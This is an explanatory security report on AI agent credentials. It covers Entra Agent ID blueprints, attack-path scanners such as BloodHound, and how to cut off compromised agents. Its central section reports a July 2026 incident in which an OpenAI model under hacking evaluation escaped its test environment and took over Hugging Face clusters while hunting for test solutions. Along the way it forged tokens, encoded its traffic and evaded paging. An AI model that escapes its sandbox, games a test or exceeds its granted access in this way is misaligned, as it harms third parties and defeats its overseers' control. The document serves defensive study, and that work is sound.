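Splitting a blueprint doesn't necessarily lower the expected number of compromised agents, but it can make it much less likely that all of them are compromised at once. Suppose 250 agents share one credential, which has a 1% chance of being stolen. On average, 0.01 × 250 = 2.5 agents are compromised. The average is the same if each agent has its own credential with the same 1% chance. With the shared credential, there is a 1% chance that all 250 agents are compromised at once. With separate credentials, if thefts are independent, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) that at least one agent is compromised, but almost no chance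 that all of them are.

Separation helps much more when some agents are easier to attack. Suppose 50 of the agents are in a test environment where the credential has a 10% chance of theft, and 200 are in production, where the chance is 0.1%. If both environments use the same credential, a thief can get it from either, so its chance of theft is

1 − 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 10.1%.

The expected number of exposed production agents is then about 20. With separate blueprints it is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, a hundred times lower. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that thefts are independent, but the reasoning supports Microsoft's advice to use separate blueprints or separate credentials for development, testing and production. Separate blueprints are safer because an attacker who steals any credential belonging to a shared blueprint can obtain tokens for all of its agents.

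Microsoft's rule is based mainly on where agents run, but an attacker can also gain access through the directory. Blueprint owners can add credentials, so a junior developer who owns a blueprint indirectly controls every agent under it. If a company puts a payroll agent under that blueprint because it runs on the same servers, an attacker who takes over the developer's account can reach the payroll. Giving the payroll agent a separate blueprint with a better-protected owner would prevent this, even if the agents still shared a runtime.

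| What the attacker controls | Reach with one blueprint | Reach with separate blueprints |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, through planted text | That agent's permissions | The same |
| A blueprint's credential or owner | Every agent | Agents under that blueprint |
| An Agent ID Administrator account | Every agent | Every agent under the tenant's own blueprints |

The last row shows why separation can't replace tight control over administrator roles. Ownership needs the same attention, especially in tenants that let any user create a blueprint. EntraDiff found that setting in Microsoft's documentation.

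### Credentials without stored secrets

A blueprint can prove its identity with a client secret (a password for software), a certificate, or a federated credential, which lets Entra accept proof from another trusted system. For production, Microsoft recommends a federated credential based on a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for a customer's service. Azure then confirms the service's identity, so the customer has no secret to store.

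An attacker who copies the service's code and settings then finds no secret they could use to authenticate as the blueprint, and nobody has to remember to replace old secrets. For services that run outside Azure, a certificate may be the practical choice. Microsoft advises keeping its private key in a protected store and replacing the certificate at least once a year.

A managed identity doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the running service, because the attacker can request tokens from Azure, much as Unit 42's agent requested one from Google's local service. Unlike someone who copied a secret, though, this attacker would probably lose access once removed from the service.

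It also would not have stopped the attacker Datadog Security Labs described, who added a new secret to the blueprint instead of stealing an existing one. A blueprint can have several credentials at once and is only as safe as the weakest of them. A company that moves to managed identities therefore also has to delete the old secrets and limit who can add new ones, as Datadog Security Labs recommends.

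Microsoft controls the blueprint and its credentials for agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents with little code. Even a tenant's administrators can't generate tokens for these agents. In September 2026 Microsoft began automatically moving older Copilot Studio agents to Entra Agent ID. Their owners no longer have a blueprint credential to lose, but they still have to decide what each agent is allowed to do.

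## Shared machine credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took over identities belonging to the company's own software services. The incident shows how the settings on machine identities affect the damage from an intrusion, though not how attackers hijack a customer's agent. As with a Microsoft blueprint, one credential worked in many places.

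OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack when the agent left the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's solutions. Hugging Face describes a single agent, but a later investigation found that about 700 took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

The main account is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints its summary, and Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) quotes many of its details. Delinea sells credential-management tools, so it has a reason to present the incident as a credential problem, but the most damaging admissions it quotes come from Hugging Face itself.

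Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July, a total given in its animated replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily counts of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130, which add up to the same total. Saturday 11 July accounted for 44% of the recovered actions. Most of the recovered actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

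### From one worker to most of the clusters

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, which are groups of machines under one control system that sets what each account can run and which secrets it can read. The agent got in through a worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets. One flaw let the agent read the worker's files, and another later let it run code in the worker.

The first flaw was enough to expose credentials, because the worker's environment variables included AWS keys and a fixed password for an internal database. Delinea concludes that if an attacker can read any file a program can read, the blast radius includes at least every credential stored with that program. A company can measure that set before an attack, though Delinea thinks few have.

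The worker could also get the credentials of the machine it ran on, much as Unit 42's test agent got a token from Google's local service. The machine's identity was more powerful than the worker's, and the agent used it to obtain tokens from the cluster that belonged to a storage driver, the software that connects programs to their disks. The tokens were valid for 24 hours.

The storage driver's accounts could start programs anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped them from giving a program full control of the machine it ran on. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) calls this excess permission the most damaging one in the intrusion. By 19:53 UTC on 11 July, the agent had administrator control of one machine, and it spread to eleven.

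Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agent read the cluster's stored secrets. One secret object, a record that the control system returns in full, contained 136 keys. Two of them enabled most of the later damage. One could add devices to Hugging Face's private network, and the other belonged to an internal connector that gave services access to the clusters.

Delinea reasonably blames the grouping of so many keys behind one permission, but splitting them up would have helped only if reading them had required different accounts. The agent seems to have been able to read secrets throughout the cluster, so if the keys had been stored in 136 separate objects, it would have needed only 135 more requests. Encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped either, because the control system decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it, as trackr.live explains. The two important keys would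 have been safer somewhere this cluster's administrators couldn't reach.

Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all its clusters and put the connector's account in a group with full administrator rights. Hugging Face, quoted by Delinea, described the stolen credential as "cluster-admin everywhere". At 22:43, the agent used it to take control of two clusters within one second, then reached most of the other clusters that had the same setting.

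That setup combined two misconfigurations, and correcting either one would have reduced the damage.

| Connector credential | Full administrator rights | Only the rights the connector needs |
|---|---|---|
| One shared by all clusters | Control of every cluster (Hugging Face's setting) | Limited access to every cluster |
| One for each cluster | Control of one cluster | Limited access to one cluster |

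The bottom row applies only if an attacker who finds one credential doesn't also find the others. If Hugging Face had made a separate credential for each cluster but kept them all in the same secret object, the agent would have read them together, and the top row would have applied.

Delinea points out that when every cluster uses the same credential, an investigator can't tell from the credential which cluster sent a request. Revoking the credential also cuts off every cluster at once.

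The stolen secrets included a private signing key that Hugging Face used to issue identity tokens, so the agent could make its own tokens instead of stealing them. Services can reject a correctly signed token, for instance if it was meant for a different service, but trackr.live notes that whoever holds the key can write the expected service name into the token. The agent's forged tokens worked on the services it tried.

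### What it could reach and what it took

The blast radius was very wide, because the agent could have done far more harm than it is known to have done. Delinea calls it narrow, but only the known harm was narrow.

| What the agent reached | What Hugging Face found it had taken or changed |
|---|---|
| Most clusters that shared the connector credential, as administrator | Programs planted on eleven machines |
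| An internal database for the dataset service | Records read, none altered, no bulk copying in the network logs |
| Some internal code repositories, with write access | One pull request, and no change that shipped |
| The signing key | Forged tokens seen only reading the agent's own private datasets |
| Customer content | Five datasets that appeared to hold solutions to hacking tests |

The only customer records the agent read were operational data about searches on the dataset service, according to the summary that Schneier on Security reprints. Hugging Face found no other affected customer-facing models or datasets, and its published software packages matched the expected versions.

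The agent's goal explains part of the gap between the two columns: it was looking for test answers, not payroll files or a ransom. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud provider was a simulation, which checks whether an action would work without performing it. A criminal group with administrator rights over the same clusters could have deleted data or held it for ransom, so the small loss is poor evidence that the settings were safe.

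*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left Hugging Face's systems. Some data did leave, since HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found Hugging Face's production configuration and credentials for several services in publicly accessible repositories. Exposed credentials are dangerous even if the agent never used them, because someone else could have copied them before Hugging Face revoked them.

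### The controls that held

The agent met several controls that limited it without anyone having to notice an attack. Delinea lists them from Hugging Face's report.

The main production database was the best protected. It accepted connections only through a private link and from approved addresses, and the agent's two attempts to connect timed out. A similar restriction kept a stolen Drift token out of Okta's Salesforce system.

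Limited permissions also helped contain the intrusion. The machine identity that the agent had borrowed had no permission to change anything in Hugging Face's cloud account, so the cloud provider refused every attempt. Hugging Face's systems also refused 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys. Although the identity was tightly restricted in the cloud account, it could get powerful tokens from the cluster.

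The agent had write access to the code repositories and used it to open a pull request aimed at the system that builds Hugging Face's software. Rules on what that system could run stopped the agent from making malicious changes to the build scripts. trackr.live credits this to a check at the moment of execution, which didn't treat a request as harmless just because it came from a known integration.

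An allowlist of web addresses also blocked early attempts to make the worker fetch cloud credentials. The allowlist worked as designed, but it covered only remote addresses, and the worker's own files also contained secrets.

Where nobody had restricted the origin of a credential, the agent could use it from anywhere. The cloud provider had issued the machine's credentials to one machine inside Hugging Face, yet they also worked from two outside hosting companies. The network key enrolled devices 181 times, mostly from an outside system. (noze instead writes that the agent reached 181 devices already on the network. Delinea's reading seems more likely, since it describes how the agent enrolled them.)

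An origin check would have blocked those outside uses, though probably not requests from the worker or the eleven machines.

### The alert that didn't page anyone

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected signals of the intrusion, and an AI system that sorts security alerts linked the signals to a single attack. According to the report, as Delinea quotes it, the tools then "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team".

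noze gives a different explanation, that nothing connected the signals while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, supports Delinea's version, because it credits the correlation of signals with revealing the compromise. The distinction matters for the repair. A company that can't connect its signals needs better analysis, but Hugging Face mainly needed the alert to wake someone up.

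SANS, a security training organisation, describes the early exploration as a series of low-confidence probes, each too weak to trigger an escalation. Thousands of failed attempts can produce many weak signals, but a system that ranks each one separately may never rank any of them highly.

The intrusion also spread over a weekend. The agent controlled its first machine at 19:53 on Saturday and used the connector credential at 22:43, so a responder paged at the start would have had almost three hours to cut it off before it reached the other clusters. After that, it took over two clusters in one second, which left no time to react. The agent's last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut its network access. By then it had held administrator rights over several clusters for nearly 40 hours.

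Hugging Face also had trouble reading the evidence because the agent had encoded much of its traffic. The first automated scan caught only about a quarter of the secrets found by a later search of the decoded traffic. If the company had replaced only the credentials from the first scan, many stolen ones would have kept working.

The analysts first tried commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack. They then ran an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines. The company estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days.

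### Repairs

Hugging Face closed the flaws in the worker and rebuilt the compromised machines. Its other repairs dealt with the settings that had let the agent spread:

- **The connector.** Hugging Face shut it down and began rebuilding it. The new one needs a separate credential for each cluster, with fewer rights, to remove both faults in the old design.
- **Machine credentials.** Programs in the clusters can no longer ask a machine for its own credentials. Delinea considers this the most effective single change, because it breaks the step from a worker to a more powerful identity.
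- **Stored credentials.** The company replaced infrastructure credentials even on clusters the agent had never entered. It also moved more programs to workload identity, in which the platform vouches for a program and no one has to store a long-lived key with it.
- **Origin checks.** Hugging Face committed to enforcing network origins more tightly and to flagging tokens used from unexpected places.
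- **Paging.** A high-severity alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

It also added stricter rules on which programs a cluster will start. Such rules could have stopped the storage driver's accounts from taking over machines, even with their excess permission.

Blocking access to machine credentials would not have protected the database password or the AWS keys in the worker's environment variables. Some system programs need the machine's credential service, and trackr.live warns that common ways of blocking it don't cover programs that share the machine's own network connection. A company that copies this repair should test which programs can still reach the service.

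Replacing credentials so widely was expensive but hard to avoid. When many systems share long-lived credentials, a company can't easily prove which systems an intruder left alone. Hugging Face also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Narrower credentials would have limited the intrusion. They would also have reduced the cleanup, because the company could have ruled out more of its systems.

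Forged tokens can still work after a company replaces the signing key. Services that check tokens often keep a copy of the old public key, and they accept forged tokens until they drop that copy or the tokens expire. A company therefore needs to know how long each service keeps its copy, and trackr.live suspects that few companies have written this down.

trackr.live recommends keeping the private key in hardware or a managed service that signs tokens without ever releasing the key. An intruder then can't copy it, but one who controls a program with permission to request signatures can still get tokens signed. The signing service also has to check what each token is for and how long it lasts.

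### Old weaknesses at a new speed

Security specialists disagree about how much the use of an AI agent mattered. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the intrusion mainly to exposed service credentials and says that only the speed and autonomy were new. It recommends familiar remedies, including least privilege and short-lived credentials. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, also blames poor security operations, but focuses on how OpenAI isolated its tests.

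The connector is strong evidence for this view. trackr.live estimates that an unhurried person with the same credential would have had the same access "by lunch". A person could also have used the storage driver's permission or read the 136 keys, so these settings were dangerous whether or not the intruder was an AI agent.

Hugging Face accepts that the weaknesses were ordinary but argues that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). An agent can test more paths than a person and replace a failed one faster, which leaves defenders with more evidence to interpret. SC Media similarly says that the flaws were in ordinary code, where anyone willing to search at machine speed could find them.

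The action counts suggest that the agent's speed helped mainly by letting it work through thousands of failures. On 11 July it averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds, all day. Delinea counts only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, in the three phases that moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. A patient human team could have carried out those actions, but it would have struggled much more with the failures.

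If each attempt had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a usable path, a person who made 250 attempts would have about a 5% chance of finding one (1 − 0.9998²⁵⁰), and an agent that made 17,600 would have about a 97% chance. The 1 in 5,000 figure is invented, and real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure. But the gap explains how a company could go years without anyone exploiting a weakness and then have an agent use it to take over a cluster in a weekend. Removing the path would reduce both chances to zero.

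The first group is right about what to fix, and Hugging Face is right that fixing it has become more urgent. Companies often leave a minor weakness alone because an attacker would need to combine it with several others that other teams have also judged minor. Delinea argues that agents have made those combinations much easier to find. That weakens the argument that a shared administrator credential is acceptable because it is deep inside the network.

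One incident isn't enough to measure how much effort an AI agent saves an attacker, since nobody ran a human team against the same systems for comparison. The intruder was also unusual, because OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model for internal use only, and the company had switched off its usual safety filters for the test. An attacker using a public model would have faced those filters and might have needed more time, but the connector credential would have worked just as well.

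## Finding risky agent permissions before an attacker does

Hugging Face's connector had administrator rights across the company's clusters before the intruding agent arrived, so the company could have found that setting first. Posture scanning software reads a company's identities and permissions and reports the risky ones, whether or not an attack is under way. Simple scanners check one setting at a time, such as whether any agent is an administrator. Attack-path scanners work out what an intruder could reach by combining settings, as Dunagan and colleagues did for machines and accounts in 2009.

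BloodHound, made by the security company SpecterOps, scans for attack paths. According to Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, penetration testers have used the free version for years to find routes through clients' networks, and the paid version helps defenders close them. In July 2026, SpecterOps extended the paid version to AI agents in Microsoft's systems. The main account of this is *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* by Shamir (2026), who runs research and development at SpecterOps, so he is describing his own company's product.

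### From a list of agents to a graph

The scan begins with an inventory of agents, their owners and the people who can call them. BloodHound's collector uses read-only permissions and doesn't read stored passwords or keys. This makes the collector a less attractive target, but it also means the scanner can detect that an agent has permission to open a vault without identifying what the secrets inside would unlock.

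The scanner then collects permissions. Finding out whose permissions an agent uses is hard because the agent often acts under a different identity from the person who calls it. In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent (its maker) can let it connect to other systems with the maker's credentials. When a colleague calls the agent, those systems check the maker's permissions, not the colleague's. The agent may also start a Power Automate flow (an automated series of steps), which may start another flow with different credentials. By then, access may not depend on the original caller's identity at all.

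BloodHound turns this information into a graph. Each agent, account, flow or resource is a point, and an arrow joins two points when one can call, control or act as the other. Shamir explains that the extension links each agent identity to its existing account in Entra, so a path can continue from the agent into the company's Azure servers and databases.

A useful graph also needs arrows for access that an account could give itself. For example, someone who is allowed to add a credential to a blueprint can't yet act as its agents, but could after adding one. SpecterOps therefore derives further relationships after collecting the data. The software then follows the arrows from every account towards the company's most important assets. SpecterOps calls the assets that control the whole environment "Tier Zero", and customers can define other protected zones.

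### A severe path made of moderate settings

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees runs three agents. A website agent answers anyone's questions about products, a staff agent helps all employees, and a payroll agent prepares a monthly report for ten payroll staff. To save time, somebody gave all three the same service account, which can read the product catalogue and administer the payroll database. That creates the path

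anyone → website agent → shared account → payroll database.

The web team knows that the agent is public by design. The identity team sees three agents sharing an account, which is untidy but common. The database team sees a service account with administrator rights, which the payroll agent uses every month. Each team could reasonably rate its own setting as a moderate risk, and the average would also be moderate, even though the settings together might let a stranger change people's salaries. Shamir likewise says that companies miss such paths because different teams may review the settings in different places, and each setting looks acceptable.

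The table shows what happens if the company removes one arrow.

| Arrow removed | Who still has a path to the payroll database | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone → website agent | All 1,000 employees | The public website agent |
| Website agent → shared account | All 1,000 employees | The website agent, until it has its own account |
| Staff agent → shared account | Anyone | The staff agent, until it has its own account |
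| Shared account → payroll database | Nobody | The payroll report, until the payroll agent has its own account |

The last arrow is the best one to remove, because every path runs through it. The company can then give the payroll agent its own account, which restores access for only the ten payroll staff. The share of employees with a path falls from 100% to 1%, and the other two agents keep working without changes. If the company closed the public agent instead, all 1,000 employees would still have a path through the staff agent.

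The graph may show paths that an attacker can't use, because someone who can call an agent can't necessarily control it. If the website agent's only tool searches the catalogue, a caller can't make it open the payroll database, even though the agent's account has access. An attacker can use the path if the agent can run code or send its own database queries, or if the attacker can edit the agent. Shamir points out that a co-author may be able to change an agent's instructions and tools while it continues to use someone else's credentials. Permission to edit an agent therefore deserves closer review than permission to call it.

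### Ranking the paths and checking the repair

Large companies can have too many paths to examine one by one. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives an average of 351 per organisation, though 42% of organisations had none and 7% had more than 1,000. Microsoft also found that a small fraction of resources accounted for a disproportionate share of the paths. SpecterOps' *Graph View* calls such places choke points and groups the findings around them, with advice on how to fix each one. According to Risky Business, BloodHound ranks repairs by how many paths each would remove, which would pick out the right arrow in the payroll example.

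SpecterOps' *Posture Page* rates a path's severity by the share of the company's users and computers that could abuse it: critical at 95% or more, high from 80%, moderate from 40% and low below that. If we count only employees, the repair would lower the payroll path from critical to low.

Under these bands, a path that 390 of the 1,000 employees could use to take over the payroll database would rate as low. The rating doesn't seem to count outsiders, so it wouldn't change if the company closed the public agent, even though that would shut out everyone on the internet. BloodHound reports impact separately from exposure, and a company should look at both before deciding that a finding can wait.

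The ranking also can't show what a repair would break. Someone who knows the payroll agent has to notice that removing the database permission would stop the monthly report, which is one reason the inventory needs to include owners.

After the repair, the company has to scan again, because an administrator might remove a permission from an account that still has the same permission through a group. SpecterOps lets customers compare the number of findings at the start and end of a period, but the number also falls when SpecterOps retires a type of finding, so a lower number doesn't always mean the company is safer.

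### Reviewing Entra agents by hand

A company without a graph tool can check many of the same settings in Entra's admin centre. In its July 2026 guidance, Datadog Security Labs recommends opening every blueprint and agent identity and reviewing the permissions administrators approved, the permissions users approved, and the Entra roles. If an agent has its own user account, the reviewer has to open that separately. Checking the blueprints is important because inherited permissions don't appear on an agent's own record.

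Microsoft's list of permitted roles is an imperfect guide. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that Microsoft bars agents from the Group Administrator role, but they can hold the Windows 365 Administrator role, which can manage security groups. Compass Security also found that agents could hold the Security Reader role, which was missing from the list. An auditor should therefore check which roles agents have instead of assuming the list is complete.

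The reviewer also needs to know who can add credentials to a blueprint, because those people can act as all of its agents. Datadog Security Labs lists the Agent ID Administrator role, any custom role that can update blueprint credentials, and two Microsoft Graph permissions that let an application take over any blueprint in the tenant. The reviewer should include blueprint owners too, since Compass Security used an owner's account in its test attack.

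Entra shows a customer the secrets on its own blueprints but not those on a supplier's. However, the customer's sign-in logs record whether a supplier's blueprint used a secret, so the customer can ask the supplier to switch to a safer credential. A secret appears in the logs only after someone uses it, so the customer won't see one that an attacker has added and is keeping for later.

For a company's own blueprints, Datadog Security Labs recommends an alert whenever someone adds a credential. Entra logs this as the same activity as adding a credential to an ordinary application, so someone has to check which one it was. The alert also works only in the tenant that owns the blueprint, so in the attack Datadog staged, the parent company could have received it, but the subsidiary that lost control of its directory could not. The subsidiary's best chance of detecting the attack was to notice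 the blueprint signing in with a secret, if the blueprint had previously used a certificate.

### Which checks are real-time?

Vendors use "real-time" loosely. Quest's *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, a sales page, advertises a view of the environment as it is "truly configured in real time". But SpecterOps tells customers how to schedule data collection, and the resulting graph is only as recent as the last collection. If the collector runs once a day, a risky change made at a random time goes uncollected for 12 hours on average and up to 24. Daily collection is still useful for finding settings that have been wrong for months.

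A scan triggered by a configuration change comes much closer to real time. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) describes a scanner for AWS permissions that a company could run on every proposed change before it takes effect. The scanner finished within a second on most test cases and within 40 seconds on the largest real one, which had 251 users, roles and other entities and 2,826 permissions. That is fast enough to call real-time, but only for checking the configuration. The scanner can't detect misuse of an existing permission. It also misses changes an attacker makes directly in an admin portal, where an alert on new credentials helps.

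Tools that detect suspicious use monitor sign-ins and actions as they happen. Detection is real-time only if the warning reaches a person or an automatic control before the attacker has finished. Hugging Face's tools linked the signals of an intrusion into its systems but paged no one, so the company gained little from their speed.

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on a program that was running an AI model in Microsoft's cloud. Identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived. A daily scan would have had about a 0.1% chance of starting in that window (86 ÷ 86,400). A person who received an alert immediately would hardly have had time to read it, so only an automatic shut-off could have acted in time. A scan is more useful beforehand, to make sure that stolen credentials can't reach much.

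Microsoft has announced a feature that detects risky agents, but in July 2026 its documentation described all of these detections as "offline", which in Microsoft's identity products usually means that the analysis happens after the sign-in. Datadog Security Labs found it unclear whether the feature was fully switched on.

### How common excess access is

Three figures often appear as evidence that software has too much access. All three have real sources, but none measures AI agents alone.

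Parkinson and colleagues cite the claim that identities use 1% of their permissions, which comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). The report covers more than 500 risk assessments of systems on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. The 1% figure combines people and software; for software alone, it was below 5%. Microsoft offered these assessments to companies trying its permission-management product, so the sample was probably not random.

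The 1% figure seems to be so low largely because companies hand out full administrator access freely, which is a serious problem in itself. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 different permissions across the three platforms and found that over half of identities were "super admins" with access to everything. An identity that held all 40,000 permissions and regularly used 400 of them would be using 1%. A year later, Microsoft put the figure at 2% overall and 3% for software, among 209 million identities in its customers' clouds.

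*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 99.8% of GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that build, test or publish code, had too much access. The study examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories, identified through activity recorded between 2019 and July 2021. At that time, GitHub gave every workflow write access unless its file contained a different setting, and only about 900 files contained any permission setting.

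The 99.8% is the share of workflows that had kept the default. The researchers argued that most such jobs only need to read code, but they didn't measure what each workflow needed. They also selected repositories in which workflows had acted on the repository, so some of those workflows must have needed write access. The figure is good evidence that developers rarely change a default, but weaker evidence of how many workflows had access they didn't need.

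The 99.8% figure is also old, and the current share is probably well below it. In February, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged. In June, GitHub (2023) said that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need, and released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions it needs.

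The third figure is that 51% of workload identities, meaning accounts used by software, are inactive. It comes from a single sentence in Microsoft's *Understanding the threat landscape for Kubernetes and containerized assets*, an April 2025 article about software that runs on clusters. Microsoft describes the accounts as completely inactive over the past year, but it doesn't define "inactive" or give the number of accounts or customers. Sharma and Sedai repeat the figure in their article on AI systems, where a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about AI.

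Microsoft's two multicloud reports define an inactive identity as one that hasn't used any permission for 90 days. By that measure, 80% of workload identities were inactive in 2022 and 40% in 2023. A later figure of 51% may describe a different population and use a different definition, so the three figures shouldn't be read as a trend.

Together, these studies make it very likely that many agents have excess access, since companies create agents in the same clouds and with the same habits as their other software. The studies can't show whether agents have more or less excess access than that software.

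### How accurate are the scanners?

No published independent test appears to measure how accurately any scanner, including BloodHound's extension, finds risky agent permissions. SpecterOps describes what the extension can find but gives no rate of missed paths or false alarms.

*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) compares its own scanner with four alternatives on a sample of 100 MCP servers. It excludes two other scanners because they examine deployed configurations and permissions instead of source code. The exclusion is fair for a study of code, but it leaves the products most relevant to agents' access untested.

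The closest evidence concerns ordinary AWS accounts. Hu and Khurshid's team tested three public tools on configurations in which an attacker could gain extra permissions. A language model wrote 500 of these configurations, which were then checked by hand. Another 31 came from a public collection and two from real companies.

| Tool | Synthetic cases missed | Public cases missed | Real cases missed |
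|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | Both |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | Both |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | Both |

The tools failed because each one recognised only some of the ways to gain permissions. PMapper followed chains of users and roles but did not check for ways to run code under another identity or reset its password. Pacu looked for 21 known patterns. The two real cases needed five or more steps, which none of the three tools could follow.

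The team's own scanner missed nothing, but that result deserves less weight because the same researchers built the scanner and most of the test cases, using much of the same material for both. Two real cases are also too few for a reliable rate. The other tools' failures are still informative, because the categories missing from those tools explain them. A company that gets a clean report from one scanner should ask which kinds of step that scanner can follow.

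The test shows little about false alarms because every case contained a real path to extra permissions, so there was no safe configuration for a tool to flag by mistake. Hu and Khurshid argue that false alarms can't occur, because each tool reports only a complete path whose steps AWS would allow. But a path can be technically possible and still harmless, such as when it leads from one trusted administrator's account to another.

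### What a scan can miss

A scanner can't check an agent that isn't in its inventory. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet in July. In May, Censys, which maps devices on the internet, had estimated more than 21,000 related endpoints. The two counts don't measure exactly the same thing, but the gap suggests how incomplete a search can be. A company knows more about its own systems than an outsider does, but it can still miss an agent that an employee connects with a work account, as happened at Vercel.

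Microsoft's own agents can be hard to list too. *The Identity Problem* (2026), by a group of independent Microsoft security practitioners, warned in March that most Copilot Studio agents were of an older type without Entra's protection. Microsoft has since begun moving them to Entra Agent ID. When BloodHound's extension launched, it didn't yet cover agents in Foundry, another Microsoft platform, so a scan that finds no path from a Foundry agent is no evidence that the agent is safe.

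SpecterOps also leaves out relationships that it can't confirm. The extension draws an "acts as" arrow only when it has established that the agent doesn't use the caller's permissions. It omits several relationships altogether, including who shares a connection with whom. This should reduce false alarms, but it will also miss real paths, possibly many. Hu and Khurshid's team tested a version of their scanner with part of each configuration hidden. When the scanner could ask up to ten questions about the hidden part, it missed 57% of the synthetic cases. With up to 100 questions, it missed 27%.

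A graph may show that an agent can use a tool without showing what access the tool's own credential gives it or what its code does. Tools are also hard to judge from outside. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested scanners on 120 deliberately malicious servers, and one scanner, mcp-scan, caught only four. That scanner mainly checks for dangerous text and combinations of tools, and its makers may have improved it since. Parkinson and colleagues suggest having a language model label what each tool can do, then checking the labels against the tool's permissions and code. They note that one wrong label could allow a dangerous combination of tools.

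A scanner can also be wrong about what a permission allows. Before Microsoft fixed the flaw that Silverfort found in the Agent ID Administrator role, a graph based on the official documentation would have missed every path from that role to an ordinary application.

Some access is necessary even though it is rarely used. If an agent runs once a year to close the company's books, a scan for accounts unused in the past 90 days has about a 75% chance (275 ÷ 365) of reporting it as inactive when run on a random date. An agent that restores backups might not run for years. Asking the owner first, and disabling the account before deleting it, would avoid most of the damage from removing access that is still needed.

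Past activity can also overstate the permissions an agent needs. Microsoft recommends fitting permissions to past activity, which works well for software that does the same thing every day. But Yang and colleagues found that agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. If an agent has been using administrator rights to read a file, a scanner that relies on past activity will recommend keeping those rights.

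The hardest case is an agent that needs all of its access, such as one that answers customers' emails. It needs the whole "lethal trifecta" because it has to read messages from strangers, look up private records and send replies. No change to its settings would remove that combination without stopping the work. Watching the agent's behaviour may not expose data theft either. Sharma and Sedai found that requests for cloud credentials looked identical whether they came from a legitimate program or one an attacker controlled.

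## Cutting off a compromised agent in time

Some agents can't do their work without a dangerous combination of access, so a company can't rely on better settings alone. If an attacker takes over such an agent, the damage depends partly on how quickly the company removes its access. The time the attacker has is

exposure time = detection delay + decision delay + enforcement delay.

Detection ends when a warning reaches a person or program that can act on it, and the decision ends when that person or program chooses a response. Enforcement ends when every system refuses the attacker's requests.

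noze's count for the Hugging Face intrusion on 11 July works out at about 5.3 actions a minute. At that pace, 15 minutes allows about 80 actions and an hour about 320. This is only an illustration, since most actions in that campaign failed and one successful action can do more harm than hundreds of others.

Suppose a warning arrives five minutes after a theft. The table compares a program that decides at once with a person who takes 20 minutes.

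| Who decides | Enforcement delay | Exposure time | Actions at the 11 July pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 minute | 6 minutes | About 30 |
| Person | 1 minute | 26 minutes | About 140 |
| Program | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | About 350 |
| Person | 60 minutes | 85 minutes | About 450 |

Automating the decision removes 77% of the exposure when enforcement takes a minute, but only 24% when the company has to wait an hour for a stolen token to expire. A company should find out how long its tokens last before buying an automatic response tool.

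### From the alert to confirmed loss of access

Suppose an invoice agent has an agent identity in Microsoft Entra for reading email, an AWS role for fetching stored invoices, and an API key for a payment company. At 10:00 an attacker gets code running on the agent's machine and copies its Entra token, its AWS credentials, the API key, and the blueprint's secret. A warning arrives at 10:05, and at 10:25 the engineer on call decides to cut the agent off.

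The engineer first stops the agent's process. The attacker loses access to the machine, but the copied credentials remain valid and still work on the attacker's own computer. Stopping the process first still makes sense, because if the engineer replaced the credentials while the attacker controlled the machine, the attacker could copy the new ones too.

At 10:26 the engineer disables the agent identity, and Entra stops issuing tokens for it. The attacker's token, issued at 9:55 for one hour, may still work until 10:55. The engineer also deletes the blueprint's secret, which would otherwise let the attacker act as any other agent built from that blueprint. If the engineer only added a new secret, the attacker could still use the old one.

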